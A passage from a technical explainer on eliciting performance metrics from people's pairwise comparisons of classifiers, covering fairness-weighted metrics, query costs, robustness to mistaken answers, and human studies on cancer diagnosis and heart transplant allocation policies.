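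In the first stage, both age groups always have the same error rates s, so there is no gap between them and the cost is (1 − λ)⟨a, s⟩. One run of LPME finds the direction of a, since the factor 1 − λ does not affect the answers.

In the second stage, the learner gives the older group a trivial classifier and varies only the younger group's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. If the trivial classifier flags everyone, the older group has a miss rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1. The gaps between the groups are then m and 1 − f for any values of m and f, so the learner can drop the absolute value signs.

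Let β = λb/(1 − λ) be the gap weights relative to the error weights. The younger group makes up half of each class, so its own errors enter the overall cost with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. After division by 1 − λ, the cost is

(0.4 + β₁)m + (0.3 − β₂)f + constant.

LPME returns the ratio of the second weight to the first, which is 0.182 for the director. One ratio is not enough for two unknowns, so the learner repeats the run with a classifier that clears everyone in the older group. The signs of the gap weights are now reversed:

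(0.4 − β₁)m + (0.3 + β₂)f + constant.

This time the ratio is 2. Solving the two equations gives β = (0.15, 0.20), and scaling it to length one gives b = (0.6, 0.8).

With three groups, the learner gives two of them the same trivial classifier and varies the rates of the third. This gives the sum of the gap weights between the third group and each of the others. Repeating this for each group gives three sums, which the learner can solve for the three pairs' weights.

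**A search for λ.** In the third stage, the older group's predictions are random guesses and the younger group's error rates are all at least as high as the older group's. The signs of the gaps are again known, and the weights on the younger group's rates are proportional to

(1 − λ)(0.4, 0.3) + λ(0.6, 0.8).

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the ratio of the second weight to the first goes from 0.75 to 1.33. Each candidate λ has its own best point on a small sphere, and the director's true cost at that point is lowest when the candidate equals her own λ. The cost has a single minimum, so the four-comparison binary search from the two-class method also works here, and it ends close to 0.2.

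This last search is not necessary, because the second stage has already determined λ. Since b has length one, β has length λ/(1 − λ). In the example that length is 0.25, so λ = 0.2. Hiranandani and colleagues calculate λ this way in their later work on quadratic metrics, without asking further questions.

Calculating λ also avoids a case where the search fails. If an oracle weighs gaps in the same proportions as errors, so that b = a, and the younger group makes up the same share of every class, then the direction in the third stage is the same for every λ. The answers then contain no information about λ. Hiranandani and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, but it includes a common default, giving every error and every gap the same weight.

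### What λ means

The director's answers depend only on the products (1 − λ)a and λb. If the lengths of a and b were free, λ could take any value between 0 and 1 without changing any answers. For example, λ = 0.5 with a = (1.28, 0.96) and b = (0.24, 0.32) gives the same two products as before. λ has a definite value only if a and b each have a fixed length. Normalising them jointly is not enough, because the learner could still lengthen one, shorten the other and change λ to compensate.

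That value still depends on how the weights are normalized. Suppose an oracle has the same a and λ, but the only gap it cares about is the one in miss rates, so b = (1, 0). If each list were scaled so that its weights summed to 1, rather than the squares of its weights, the same preferences would give λ = 0.15 instead of 0.2. Reporting the exchange rate between a gap and an overall error rate is therefore clearer than reporting λ alone.

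Setting λ = 0.5, which may look like an even balance between accuracy and fairness, can reward a classifier for doing worse on one group. Suppose the director kept the same a and b with λ = 0.5, and the classifier served older patients better. Raising their miss rate by one point would add 0.20 to the cost through the overall miss rate and subtract 0.30 through the smaller gap. The metric would therefore count missing more cancers among older patients as an improvement, although nobody gained. With λ = 0.2, the same change would add 0.32 and subtract only 0.12. Before using an elicited metric, a clinic should check whether it rewards this kind of levelling down and, if so, ask the oracle whether she intends that.

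### The cost of more groups

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on 100 random metrics for every combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, using error-free answers and a tolerance of 0.001. The recovered metrics were close to the true ones. The error in a grew with the number of classes but not the number of groups, since the first stage never compares groups. The error in the gap weights grew with both. The error in λ grew with the number of groups but not the number of classes, possibly because errors in a and b partly cancelled out.

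The theoretical guarantee for λ is also weaker than those for the weights, because the search uses estimates of a and b. With error-free answers, the bound on the errors in the weights is proportional to the tolerance, while the bound for λ shrinks only with the square root of the tolerance. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller therefore makes the bound for λ only about ten times smaller.

For m groups, the method runs LPME once for the error weights and twice for each pair of groups. With two classes and two groups, this takes 568 comparisons at the published tolerance, not counting the questions about signs. With five classes and five groups, it takes about 70,000, because there are 20 types of error and ten pairs of groups. If the oracle weighs the gaps between all pairs of groups equally, one split of the groups is enough, and the count falls to about 10,000.

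The later paper replaces absolute gaps with squared ones, so that a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10. Its general form also allows products of gaps in different classes. A squared gap has no kink, so the learner can keep the second group at random guessing throughout and doesn't need the trivial classifiers. It runs the quadratic procedure once for each pair of groups. With one rate per class and a tolerance of 0.01, the learner asked an average of 332 questions for two classes and two groups, and about 19,000 for five classes and five groups. Judging by the scales of the plots, the average errors reached about 0.003 for a and 0.012 for λ. The errors in the gap matrices added up to as much as 0.5, compared with a total of 2 for the lengths of the matrices themselves.

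### Ranking real classifiers

Errors in the weights matter only if they change which classifier scores higher. In the fairness paper, Hiranandani and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets and ranked them by the metrics of 100 simulated oracles. They compared these rankings with those from the elicited metrics and from common defaults. The elicited metrics reproduced the oracles' rankings almost perfectly, and the defaults did worse. Eliciting only λ and using default weights for errors and gaps was also worse than eliciting all three parts. On three of the four datasets, random weights in the right order of importance did better than equal weights.

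In their paper on quadratic metrics, Hiranandani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 80 classifiers per dataset. Without fairness terms, the elicited quadratic metrics reproduced the true ranking on all four datasets, which had between two and seven classes. Neither accuracy nor the linear part of the oracle's own metric did so. The results below are for the Adult (income) and Default (unpaid credit-card debt) datasets, with squared gaps between men and women included in the oracle's metric. They are given as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs.

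| Metric used for ranking | Adult | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all errors and gaps | 0.376 | 0.495 |
| The oracle's true error weights, no fairness term | 0.592 | 0.906 |
| Elicited with absolute gaps | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Elicited with squared gaps | 0.997 | 0.998 |

On Adult, the equal weights ordered 69% of the pairs correctly, and the elicited metric with squared gaps ordered more than 99% correctly. The differences were much smaller on NDCG, which depends mostly on the top of the ranking, and all four metrics scored above 0.98. Elicitation may therefore add less for someone who wants only a good classifier from an existing list than for someone who needs the whole ranking.

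The oracles were simulated with randomly drawn weights, so their metrics were usually far from any default. These tests confirm that errors in the elicited weights make a ranking only slightly worse. They don't measure how much worse a default metric would be for a real expert, whose weights might be closer to it.

### When the assumed form is wrong

The third row of the table also tests the method's assumptions, since the learner assumed absolute gaps and the oracle used squared ones. The ranking was still good. Assuming no curvature was more harmful. In a further experiment on the same two datasets, Hiranandani and colleagues fitted linear metrics to oracles that used quadratic metrics, and Kendall's tau fell to between 0.45 and 0.77.

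They intended that experiment to show that a simpler metric can save questions with little loss in ranking quality. Quadratic metrics that used only the correct-prediction rates ranked nearly as well as those that used every type of error. But both datasets have two classes, where each error rate is one minus a correct-prediction rate, so the simpler metric omits no information. Testing whether it is safe to ignore which wrong class a classifier chooses would require at least three classes.

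Both fairness metrics also treat a gap as equally bad in either direction. They therefore cannot represent an oracle who minds a ten-point gap more when it disadvantages the group that has been treated worse in the past. The algorithms return weights whatever her answers are, so the learner would not automatically detect the mismatch. Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that a real oracle's metric may not match the assumed form, and warn that a wrongly elicited metric could harm some groups.

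The third stage of the fairness method can check whether the penalty for a gap is proportional to its size, though this stage is not needed to find λ. With two classes and a sphere of radius 0.2, the second stage's queries involve gaps of 30 to 70 points, and the third stage's involve gaps of at most 20. If the penalty is proportional, both stages should give the same λ. If the oracle squares the gaps, an extra point matters five times as much at 50 points as at 10, so the third stage will give a much smaller value. At the published tolerance, the check takes 40 comparisons. Gaps among usable classifiers are often small too, so when the two values disagree, the third stage's is probably the better guide.

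### Group rates and individual patients

Even a metric with the right form can reflect only what group rates measure. Suppose the four subgroups have equal numbers of cancer patients, and a classifier has the following miss rates.

| | Under 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 25% | 5% |
| Men | 5% | 25% |

The miss rate is 15% for women, for men, for younger patients and for older patients. A metric that compares only the sexes or only the age groups therefore shows no gap, yet a young woman with cancer is five times as likely to be missed as a young man with cancer. The learner could treat the four subgroups as separate groups, since the method only requires that groups do not overlap. With two classes, this raises the number of comparisons from 568 to 2,328. Dividing the patients further, for example by ethnicity, would raise it again and leave fewer patients for estimating each rate.

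Finer groups still do not guarantee that similar people receive similar treatment. Many of the classifiers in these queries are randomised, so two patients with identical scans can receive different diagnoses by chance. A deterministic classifier with the same group rates gets the same score. Hiranandani and colleagues accept that every fairness measure based on group rates has this limit, and that such measures also have problems when groups change over time or records assign people to the wrong group. An oracle who objects to the randomness cannot express this by comparing rates. She would need to see how the classifiers treat individual patients, and the metric would need another term to represent her objection.

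## Wrong answers and estimated rates

The simulated oracles so far always answered correctly. A person who compares two nearly equal classifiers may pick the wrong one, and the rates she sees are estimates from a limited number of patients. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for both problems in their two-class paper, and they use the same model of wrong answers in their later papers.

### Mistakes in close calls

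The model has one parameter, the margin ε_Ω. The oracle may answer wrongly only when her scores for two options differ by less than this margin. The model does not specify how often she does, so a guarantee must hold even if all her answers to these close comparisons are wrong in the most harmful way.

The radiologist's weights are (0.970, 0.243), scaled so that their squares sum to 1. On this scale, a margin of 0.001 is equivalent to about one missed cancer, or four false alarms, per 1,000 patients. In the first two rounds of her search on the synthetic population, neighbouring classifiers differ by more than that, so she makes no mistakes. In the third round, she compares the classifiers at 11.3° and 16.9°, which lie on either side of her true angle of 14.0° and are almost tied. The correct answer keeps the interval from 11.3° to 22.5°, and the wrong one keeps the interval from 5.6° to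 16.9°. Both intervals contain the true angle because the halves that the search chooses between overlap.

From the fourth round on, wrong answers can make the search discard the true angle. The search never returns to a discarded interval, but later correct answers move it towards the end of the remaining interval nearest the true angle. If the radiologist's answers to close questions are as unhelpful as possible, the search ends at 2.5 or 6.2 false alarms per missed cancer instead of 4. It cannot end at 1 or 20, because the questions that ruled those out were not close.

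Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered weight is at most

√2 ε + (2/k₀)√(2k₁ε_Ω).

The first term comes from the tolerance ε and is the same as for error-free answers. The second comes from wrong answers, and extra rounds do not reduce it. The constants k₀ and k₁ are such that, for any small distance ν, the share of patients whose probability of cancer is within ν of the oracle's best threshold on either side is between k₀ν and k₁ν. If few patients are near the threshold, k₀ is small and the bound is loose, because moving the threshold reclassifies few patients and hardly changes the score.

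The square root appears because the score is flat near its peak. Moving the threshold a distance d from its best value reclassifies a number of patients proportional to d, and the average loss on each is also proportional to d. The total loss is therefore proportional to d², so a margin 100 times smaller makes the second term only ten times smaller. For the radiologist, k₀ is about 0.53 and k₁ about 0.85, so with a tolerance of 0.02 the bound is 0.18, compared with a largest error of 0.13 in the worst cases above.

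The proof has two weak points. First, it assumes that the search ends at a classifier within one margin of the favourite. In the radiologist's worst case, the final classifier is more than two margins below the favourite, because several answers about nearly tied classifiers can err in the same direction. This affects the constant in the bound but not the square root. Second, the proof restricts the density of patients only near the best threshold. If hardly anyone had a probability of cancer between 50% and 71%, two of the classifiers in the first round would be nearly tied, and a wrong answer about them could make the search discard the true angle immediately. The learner can check the data for such gaps before asking any questions.

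### Noise and the size of the ball

LPME, the search on a sphere for metrics with several weights, has a similar bound. With k weights and a sphere of radius ϱ, the distance between the true and recovered weights is at most of order

√k (ε + √(ε_Ω/ϱ)).

The oracle's score at an angle θ from her favourite point is lower by ϱ(1 − cos θ), or about ϱθ²/2. If the radius ϱ is 0.2 and the margin is 0.001, she may fail to distinguish her favourite from any point within 0.1 radians (about 6°) of it.

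Symmetric questions greatly reduce this error. With two weights, the two points can be opposite each other on the circle, and their scores differ by 2ϱ times the sine of the angle between the midpoint of the search interval and the truth. The oracle can then err only when that angle is below 0.0025 radians, a fortieth of the previous figure. The error is now proportional to the margin itself. However, the comparison relies on the metric being linear across the whole sphere.

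The published method for quadratic metrics needs small balls, but in a small ball all the classifiers have similar scores, so more of the questions fall within the margin. Hiranandani and colleagues include both effects in their bound for the linear weights a, which is of order

√k (ε + √(ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ)).

The bound for the matrix B is k times as large. Inside a ball of radius ϱ, curvature changes an option's score by at most ϱ²/2, and the difference between two options by at most ϱ². The proof treats this as extra noise and replaces ε_Ω with ε_Ω + ϱ² in the bound for LPME. Dividing by ϱ gives ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ, and the square root covers both terms.

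The paper describes this trade-off but does not derive the best radius. Setting the derivative of ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ to zero gives ϱ = √ε_Ω, where the two terms are equal. For a margin of 0.001, the values are as follows.

| Radius ϱ | Curvature term ϱ | Noise term ε_Ω/ϱ | Square root of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.58 |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.33 |
| 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
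| 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.33 |

At the best radius, the root equals √2 times the fourth root of the margin, so halving the root requires a margin 16 times smaller. The bound leaves out constants, so the best radius is only a rough guide. Still, a value of 0.25 before multiplying by √k or k√k is a weak guarantee when the vector of all the weights has length one.

With symmetric questions the curvature cancels, so the learner can use larger balls. Noise causes an error in each direction proportional to 1/ϱ, where ϱ is the radius of the balls. The step that recovers B divides this error by the distance between the centres, which is ρ − ϱ in a sphere of radius ρ. The error in B from noise is therefore proportional to 1/(ϱ(ρ − ϱ)), which is smallest when ϱ = ρ/2.

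Even so, a small margin can hide the curvature. Suppose the clinic director from the previous section may err when two classifiers differ by less than the equivalent of 0.3 percentage points of the cancer rate, a margin of about 0.001 for her. With balls of radius 0.1 in a sphere of radius 0.2, the recovered directions can be off by about 0.014 radians. Errors of 0.005 could already put B₁₁ anywhere from −0.8 to −3.2. With errors of 0.014, her answers might not even show whether improvements in the cancer rate become less valuable to her as the rate rises.

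### Rates estimated from data

Estimated rates cause errors even if the oracle makes none. For one classifier and n test patients, the estimated share of true positives is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. To be 95% sure that the error is below 0.01, a learner therefore needs about 18,400 patients. The theory treats this error as part of the margin, and halving the margin requires four times as many patients. In practice, comparing two classifiers is easier than this bound suggests if the learner tests both on the same patients, because the difference between them then depends only on the patients they label differently.

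More test patients do not help if the estimated probabilities are wrong. The learner infers the weights from the threshold of the oracle's favourite classifier, which works only if 20% of the patients given a 20% risk actually have cancer. Suppose the model predicts 10% for patients whose true risk is 20%. The radiologist's favourite classifier still flags them, but the learner reads its threshold as 10% and concludes that she equates a missed cancer with nine false alarms instead of four. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the best classifier's confusion matrix is at most proportional to the largest error in the probabilities.

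In their two-class paper, Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search on two real datasets, Magic with 19,020 cases and Breast Cancer with 569. They fitted a logistic regression to one part of each dataset and computed the confusion matrices on the other. The oracles were 28 linear metrics, 14 with positive weights and 14 with negative weights, at angles spaced 5° apart. The oracles compared the estimated confusion matrices without error. A run failed if the recovered angle differed from the true one by more than the tolerance. The table gives the share of runs that failed for two strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the regression's coefficients small.

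| Tolerance (radians) | Magic, strength 10 | Breast Cancer, strength 10 | Magic, strength 1 | Breast Cancer, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 57% | 79% | 54% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 43% | 36% | 64% |
| 0.08 | 7% | 21% | 14% | 57% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 7% | 7% | 43% |

Failures rise as the tolerance tightens because a run passes only if its error is within the tolerance. A finite sample gives only a finite number of different confusion matrices, so the estimated edge has steps. All the angles on one step give the same matrix, so comparisons between them are exact ties. The search gets stuck at the nearest achievable matrix, and if that leaves an error of 0.04 radians, the run passes at a tolerance of 0.05 and fails at 0.02. The extra rounds add no information, but they don't necessarily make the estimate worse, since they stay inside the interval already found.

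Passing at 0.11 is not a high standard. For the radiologist, it allows anything from 2.7 to 7.4 false alarms per missed cancer.

Hiranandani and colleagues conclude that elicitation improves with larger datasets. The results fit that conclusion, but the evidence is weak because there are only two datasets and they differ in more than size. If a model separates the classes well, few cases have intermediate probabilities, and the steps there are long even in a large sample. This may also explain why the stronger regularisation, which pulls the predicted probabilities towards the middle, did better at most tolerances.

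Results for ratio metrics were also worse on Magic, where the recovered and true metrics ranked different classifiers highest in two of six cases, compared with none on the synthetic population.

### Mistakes at any distance

A tired doctor may misread a column or click the wrong button even when the difference between the two options is large. The margin model allows for such mistakes only if the margin is so wide that the model guarantees almost nothing.

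Some evidence suggests that people can answer easy questions wrongly. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant in their heart transplant study ten further questions after fitting the weights. On average, 8.8% of these answers contradicted the fitted weights by more than 0.1, on a scale where the weights sum to 1 and each objective runs from 0 to 1. Some of these contradictions may be slips, while others may reflect errors in the fitted weights or nonlinear preferences.

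If the radiologist gives the wrong answer to one question in ten, however far apart the classifiers are, she has about a 5% chance of getting all 28 questions right. Some wrong answers do no harm. For example, if she wrongly prefers the first classifier to the second in round one, the search still keeps the correct half.

A wrong answer to the next question causes a larger error. She prefers the classifier at 22.5° to the one at 45° by 0.021, about 20 times the margin used above, but clicks the one at 45° by mistake. That classifier now appears to be the best of the five, so the search keeps the interval from 22.5° to 67.5° and discards her true angle of 14.0°. She answers the other 27 questions correctly, and each later round keeps the left half. The search returns 23.2°, or 2.3 false alarms per missed cancer instead of 4.

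A wrong answer to the third question causes an even larger error. The classifier at 45° now appears worse than both of its neighbours, so the algorithm treats scores as rising from left to right and keeps the interval from 45° to 90°. The result is 45.7°, which would mean that she considers a missed cancer slightly less harmful than a false alarm. A wrong answer in the sixth round would have moved the result by less than 1°.

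### Repeating, going back and updating

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and accept the majority answer. The table below shows how this works with an error rate of 10%. The last two columns give the total number of questions and the chance that every majority answer is right.

| Answers per question | Chance that the majority is wrong | Four comparisons per round | One comparison per round |
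|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28 questions, 5% | 7 questions, 48% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 84 questions, 45% | 21 questions, 82% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 140 questions, 79% | 35 questions, 94% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 196 questions, 93% | 49 questions, 98% |

If the metric is linear, the search can use one well-chosen comparison per round, which leaves far more room to repeat each question. But the number of repetitions needed rises steeply with the error rate. If the radiologist were wrong 40% of the time, she would have to answer each question well over 100 times to get the majority's error below 1%. This calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she remembers her previous answer, or misunderstands the table in the same way each time, repeating the question does little to reduce the error.

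In an A/B test, different users supply the repeated answers. Hiranandani and colleagues' paper on quadratic metrics suggests using fewer participants in the early rounds, when the classifiers are far apart, and more in the later ones. This is sensible because large differences take fewer people to detect. But a company should still require more certainty in the early rounds, where a mistake does the most harm.

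Noisy binary search instead uses its extra questions to check earlier answers. Before narrowing an interval further, it checks whether the peak lies inside, and if the peak seems to lie outside, it returns to a wider interval. After the radiologist's slip on the second question, the learner could ask her to compare the classifiers at 11.3° and 22.5°. Her preference for the first would show that the peak lies to the left of 22.5°, and the search would return to a wider interval. A check can also go wrong, but as long as she is right more often than not, later checks undo more mistakes than they cause. The number of questions still grows in proportion to log(1/ε), with a constant that depends on the error rate. At a 10% error rate, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information, so any method needs nearly twice as many questions as with perfect answers.

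Bayesian updating never rules out an angle. The learner starts with a probability for each possible angle and multiplies it by 0.9 if the angle agrees with an answer and by 0.1 if it does not. If the metric is linear, the wrong answer to the second question suggests an angle above 32.9°. If all angles start out equally likely, the probability that the angle is below 32.9° falls from 37% to 6%. Two correct answers to the same question then raise it to 84%.

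This method needs an assumed error rate. If that rate is too low, one wrong answer takes many correct answers to undo. A more realistic version would make mistakes less likely as the difference between the options grows, as logistic choice models do. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the results also depend on the starting probabilities and on how the learner selects questions. They add that the computation can be heavy, and that the method gives a measure of uncertainty but usually no worst-case guarantee.

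### Robust methods for several weights

Cutting-plane methods can handle wrong answers on close calls with less effort. Zilberstein and colleagues remove only the weights that contradict an answer by more than a margin δ. This keeps the true weights in the remaining region despite any mistake within the margin, but the learner has to choose δ in advance and the region cannot shrink as far. Their method also tries to keep the two options in each question a set distance apart, so that they don't become nearly identical as the region shrinks.

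Sieving is more sensitive to errors because it combines answers to rule out options it never asks about. If an inference adds comparisons with coefficients that sum to B, an error of δ in each can add up to a total error of Bδ. With B = 20 and δ = 0.01, the method could reject an option that is better by 0.2. Zilberstein and colleagues show that limiting B controls this loss. The method may then remove fewer options in each round, and its limit on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed.

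They also repeated their six-weight simulation with noisy answers, at a tolerance of 0.05. For each question, the simulated oracle added a random number between −δ and δ to one option's score. The two-phase method, which combines cutting planes and sieving, had 30% less error than the binary search of Ge and colleagues. At the highest noise level, δ = 0.1, its error stayed below 0.35, which is still large because an error of 0.35 is an angle of about 20° between the true and recovered weights. The noise could change an answer only when the two scores differed by less than δ, so the simulation did not test either method on mistakes like the radiologist's misplaced click.

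## Elicitation studies with people

A study with people can only test whether the recovered metric predicts their answers to further questions, or whether they like what it recommends, because nobody knows the true weights of a doctor or a patient. In a simulation, the oracle's weights are known, so researchers can check how close the search came to them.

### The first user study

Ali and colleagues carried out the first elicitation study with people in 2022, three years after the framework appeared. Their ten participants were 25 to 28 years old and had all been to university. Five knew nothing about machine learning, and only two reported any knowledge of healthcare. The task was cancer diagnosis, and the confusion matrices came from a logistic regression on 699 breast tumour samples. Participants saw two confusion matrices side by side, each shown as a flow chart and a bar chart, and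 chose one by clicking the button under it.

After practising with the charts, each participant answered the questions in the two-class search. The search covered alarm thresholds from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.05, which takes five rounds of four comparisons. Participants then answered 15 random comparisons without being told that the search had ended. Ali and colleagues counted how many of these 15 answers the recovered metric predicted.

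| Weight on true positives | False alarms as bad as one missed cancer | Participants | Test answers predicted, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | 1.8 | 1 | 13 |
| 0.672 | 2.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.859 | 6.1 | 3 | 13, 15, 15 |
| 0.875 | 7.0 | 3 | 13, 14, 14 |
| 0.969 | 31 | 2 | 13, 15 |

The metrics predicted 136 of the 150 test answers, or 91%. They predicted at least 87% of the answers for nine participants and 73% for the tenth. In interviews afterwards, all ten knew which error they considered worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two confusion matrices was easier. This supports the premise of metric elicitation, though the participants were not doctors but people choosing a system for their own doctor to use.

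The weights are not precise to three decimals, because the search can return only multiples of 1/64. Six of the ten participants have a weight of 0.859 or 0.875, which are neighbouring values, so the search barely distinguishes them. For the two with a weight of 0.969, the final interval runs from 20 to 63 false alarms per missed cancer. Neighbouring thresholds in the last round were only 0.016 apart, so with about 350 test patients, some of the confusion matrices may have been identical. Participants had no button for a tie.

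### The missing baseline

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that without a baseline, nobody can tell how effective the method is. All ten participants gave missed cancers more weight than false alarms, so a much simpler rule might have predicted most of their answers.

The synthetic population from the two-class search gives a rough idea. Suppose the learner draws pairs of thresholds evenly between 0 and 1. Always predicting that a participant will choose the classifier that misses fewer cancers gives the same answer as the ten recovered metrics for about 91% of pairs on average. A single shared metric that equates one missed cancer with seven false alarms gives the same answer for about 94%. It matches eight of the ten metrics at least 95% of the time, but the two lowest only 75 to 79% of the time. These figures show that 91% agreement is weak evidence that the personal weights were needed.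 They assume error-free answers and different data from the study's, so a shared metric might have done better or worse in the study itself.

Fifteen test questions are also too few to tell good metrics from fairly good ones. A metric that predicts 82% of a participant's answers in the long run has a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 15 right.

Two baselines would be easy to add. One is the average metric of the other nine participants. The other, which Ali and colleagues suggest, is the participant's own guess at the ratio, such as "ten times worse". If the guess predicted her answers equally well, the 20 comparisons would have added nothing.

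Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, did include a baseline, although a different one. They asked online workers to compare policies for giving scarce intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 policies came from a simulation with British data, and participants saw each policy's results, such as life-years saved and survival in six age groups. Everyone answered ten questions that an algorithm chose based on their earlier answers and ten random ones, with three unrelated puzzles in between. Half began with the random questions. Each set of answers led to one recommended policy, and participants ended by choosing between the two.

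Of the 193 people in the analysis, 94 preferred the policy from the adaptive questions, 61 preferred the one from the random questions, and 38 were indifferent. Choosing questions adaptively therefore made a moderate difference. The order of the two sets of questions had no detectable effect.

Johnston and colleagues also argue that people's preferences were too varied for a single recommendation, since 128 of the 193 participants gave a sequence of answers that nobody else did. This is less convincing, because two people with the same preferences can easily give different sequences if each makes one or two mistakes in ten questions.

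### Whole policies for donor hearts

The largest test of the full process, from questions to a finished policy, is the 2026 heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues. Participants compared two sets of yearly results for the whole US system. Six figures described each set:

- the average years of life gained per donor heart;
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list;
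- the share of patients who receive a heart within a year;
- the transplant rate for patients from deprived areas;
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match, because of blood type O or antibodies that rule out many donors;
- the average distance a heart travels.

A participant could choose either set or answer "too close to call".

Zilberstein and colleagues recruited participants through academic communities. Of the 48 people who started, 22 left after an average of 8.3 questions. The analysis covers only the 26 who finished, of whom 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the north-east of the United States. The published demographics cover age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether any participant was a transplant patient or a surgeon. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centres, but the similar number does not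 make the sample representative of those centres' patients or staff.

With the two-phase algorithm and a tolerance of 0.05, participants needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Each participant then answered ten random test questions. The recovered weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. These figures are lower than in the cancer study, but the task was harder because participants had to weigh six quantities instead of two.

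Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict people's choices better than a weighted sum. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. Three models (gpt-5.4-mini, gpt-6-luna and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters) predicted each person's test answers from their earlier answers and explanations. For these participants, the weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time and the models between 64.6% and 73.1%. When the models also received the weighted sum's prediction, which they could override, their accuracy rose to between 72.3% and 79.2%. This was still below the weighted sum's accuracy, so their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected.

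The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130, and at least two of the models were small. The result is still useful because the written explanations could have revealed thresholds or exceptions that a weighted sum cannot represent, yet the models gained nothing from the explanations. A comparison with the group's average weights would have been just as informative, since the policy used those weights.

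### What the policy scores mean

The average weights were 0.37 for life-years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for transplants within a year, 0.10 for hard-to-match patients, 0.09 for patients from deprived areas and 0.04 for distance. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximise this metric on records from January to March 2019, then simulated the rest of the year. They compared it with the current US rules, with a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years, and with a planner who knew every donor and patient in advance.

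| | Current rules | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, deprived areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
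| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score on the elicited metric | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The main result, in the last row, is that the current rules achieve 66% of the best possible score and the optimised policy achieves 95%. Both scores use the elicited metric. The optimised policy was designed to do well on that metric and the current rules were not, so its higher score is unsurprising. The comparison does not test whether the metric represents what people want.

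The ratio also depends on where the scale starts, which cannot be determined from comparisons. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave all the participants' choices the same, but the current rules would then achieve 76% of the best score. Measuring how much of the gap between the current rules and perfect foresight a policy closes avoids this problem. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap and the greedy policy 77%. The greedy policy, which needs no elicitation, therefore achieves most of the improvement, although the elicited metric did lead to better results for both disadvantaged groups.

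A stronger argument for the optimised policy is that it beats the current rules on five of the six measures, all except distance. Anyone who gives distance little enough weight should prefer it, whatever their other weights. The main caution is that both the policy and the evaluation rely on a statistical model's predictions of how long each patient would live. A policy that picks the patients with the highest predictions will also pick some whose predictions are too high, so the real gain in life-years is probably smaller than the difference between 4.5 and 10.1.

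The range of survival rates in the questions matters too. In the published example of a query, the two options had waiting-list survival rates of 53.5% and 67.4%, far below the roughly 87% that all four simulated policies achieved. If a lost percentage point matters more to people at 55% than at 87%, the weight of 0.28 is too high for choosing among these policies.

### Asking about outcomes or about decisions

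Earlier studies of organ allocation mostly asked people about decisions. The US transplant network, for example, asked which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count more in a patient's priority score. Someone may favour younger patients only because she expects them to gain more years of life. Zilberstein and colleagues object to this confusion of means and ends. In such a case, it is better to ask how much she values those years and let an optimiser work out the role of age. Her answers about outcomes also give the optimiser a target, unlike her answers about individual patients.

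But some people care about how a decision is made as well as its results. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donor kidney. Four thought waiting time mattered because those who have waited longest should go first. Others wanted to give lower priority to patients who had behaved irresponsibly, or refused to penalise patients for things outside their control. None of the six figures in the heart study shows whether the system respects the queue or takes account of past conduct, so participants who held such principles could not express them.

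Comparisons of confusion matrices have the same limitation. For instance, they cannot reveal that an oracle objects to using a patient's postcode to diagnose the patient.

### Answers that change on repetition

Neither Ali and colleagues nor Zilberstein and colleagues reports asking anyone the same question on different days. The best evidence on whether people repeat their answers comes from questions about individual kidney patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, including six that appeared in every session. In the larger of two experiments, the 52 people analyzed gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated questions and 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to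 a repeated question.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights from all their answers and found that participants were less consistent when the two patients had similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial questions), which fits the usual noise model. Carelessness seems to explain little of the inconsistency, since the unusual answers took longer than the usual ones, and participants went back less than 2% of the time when a window asked them to confirm their choice.

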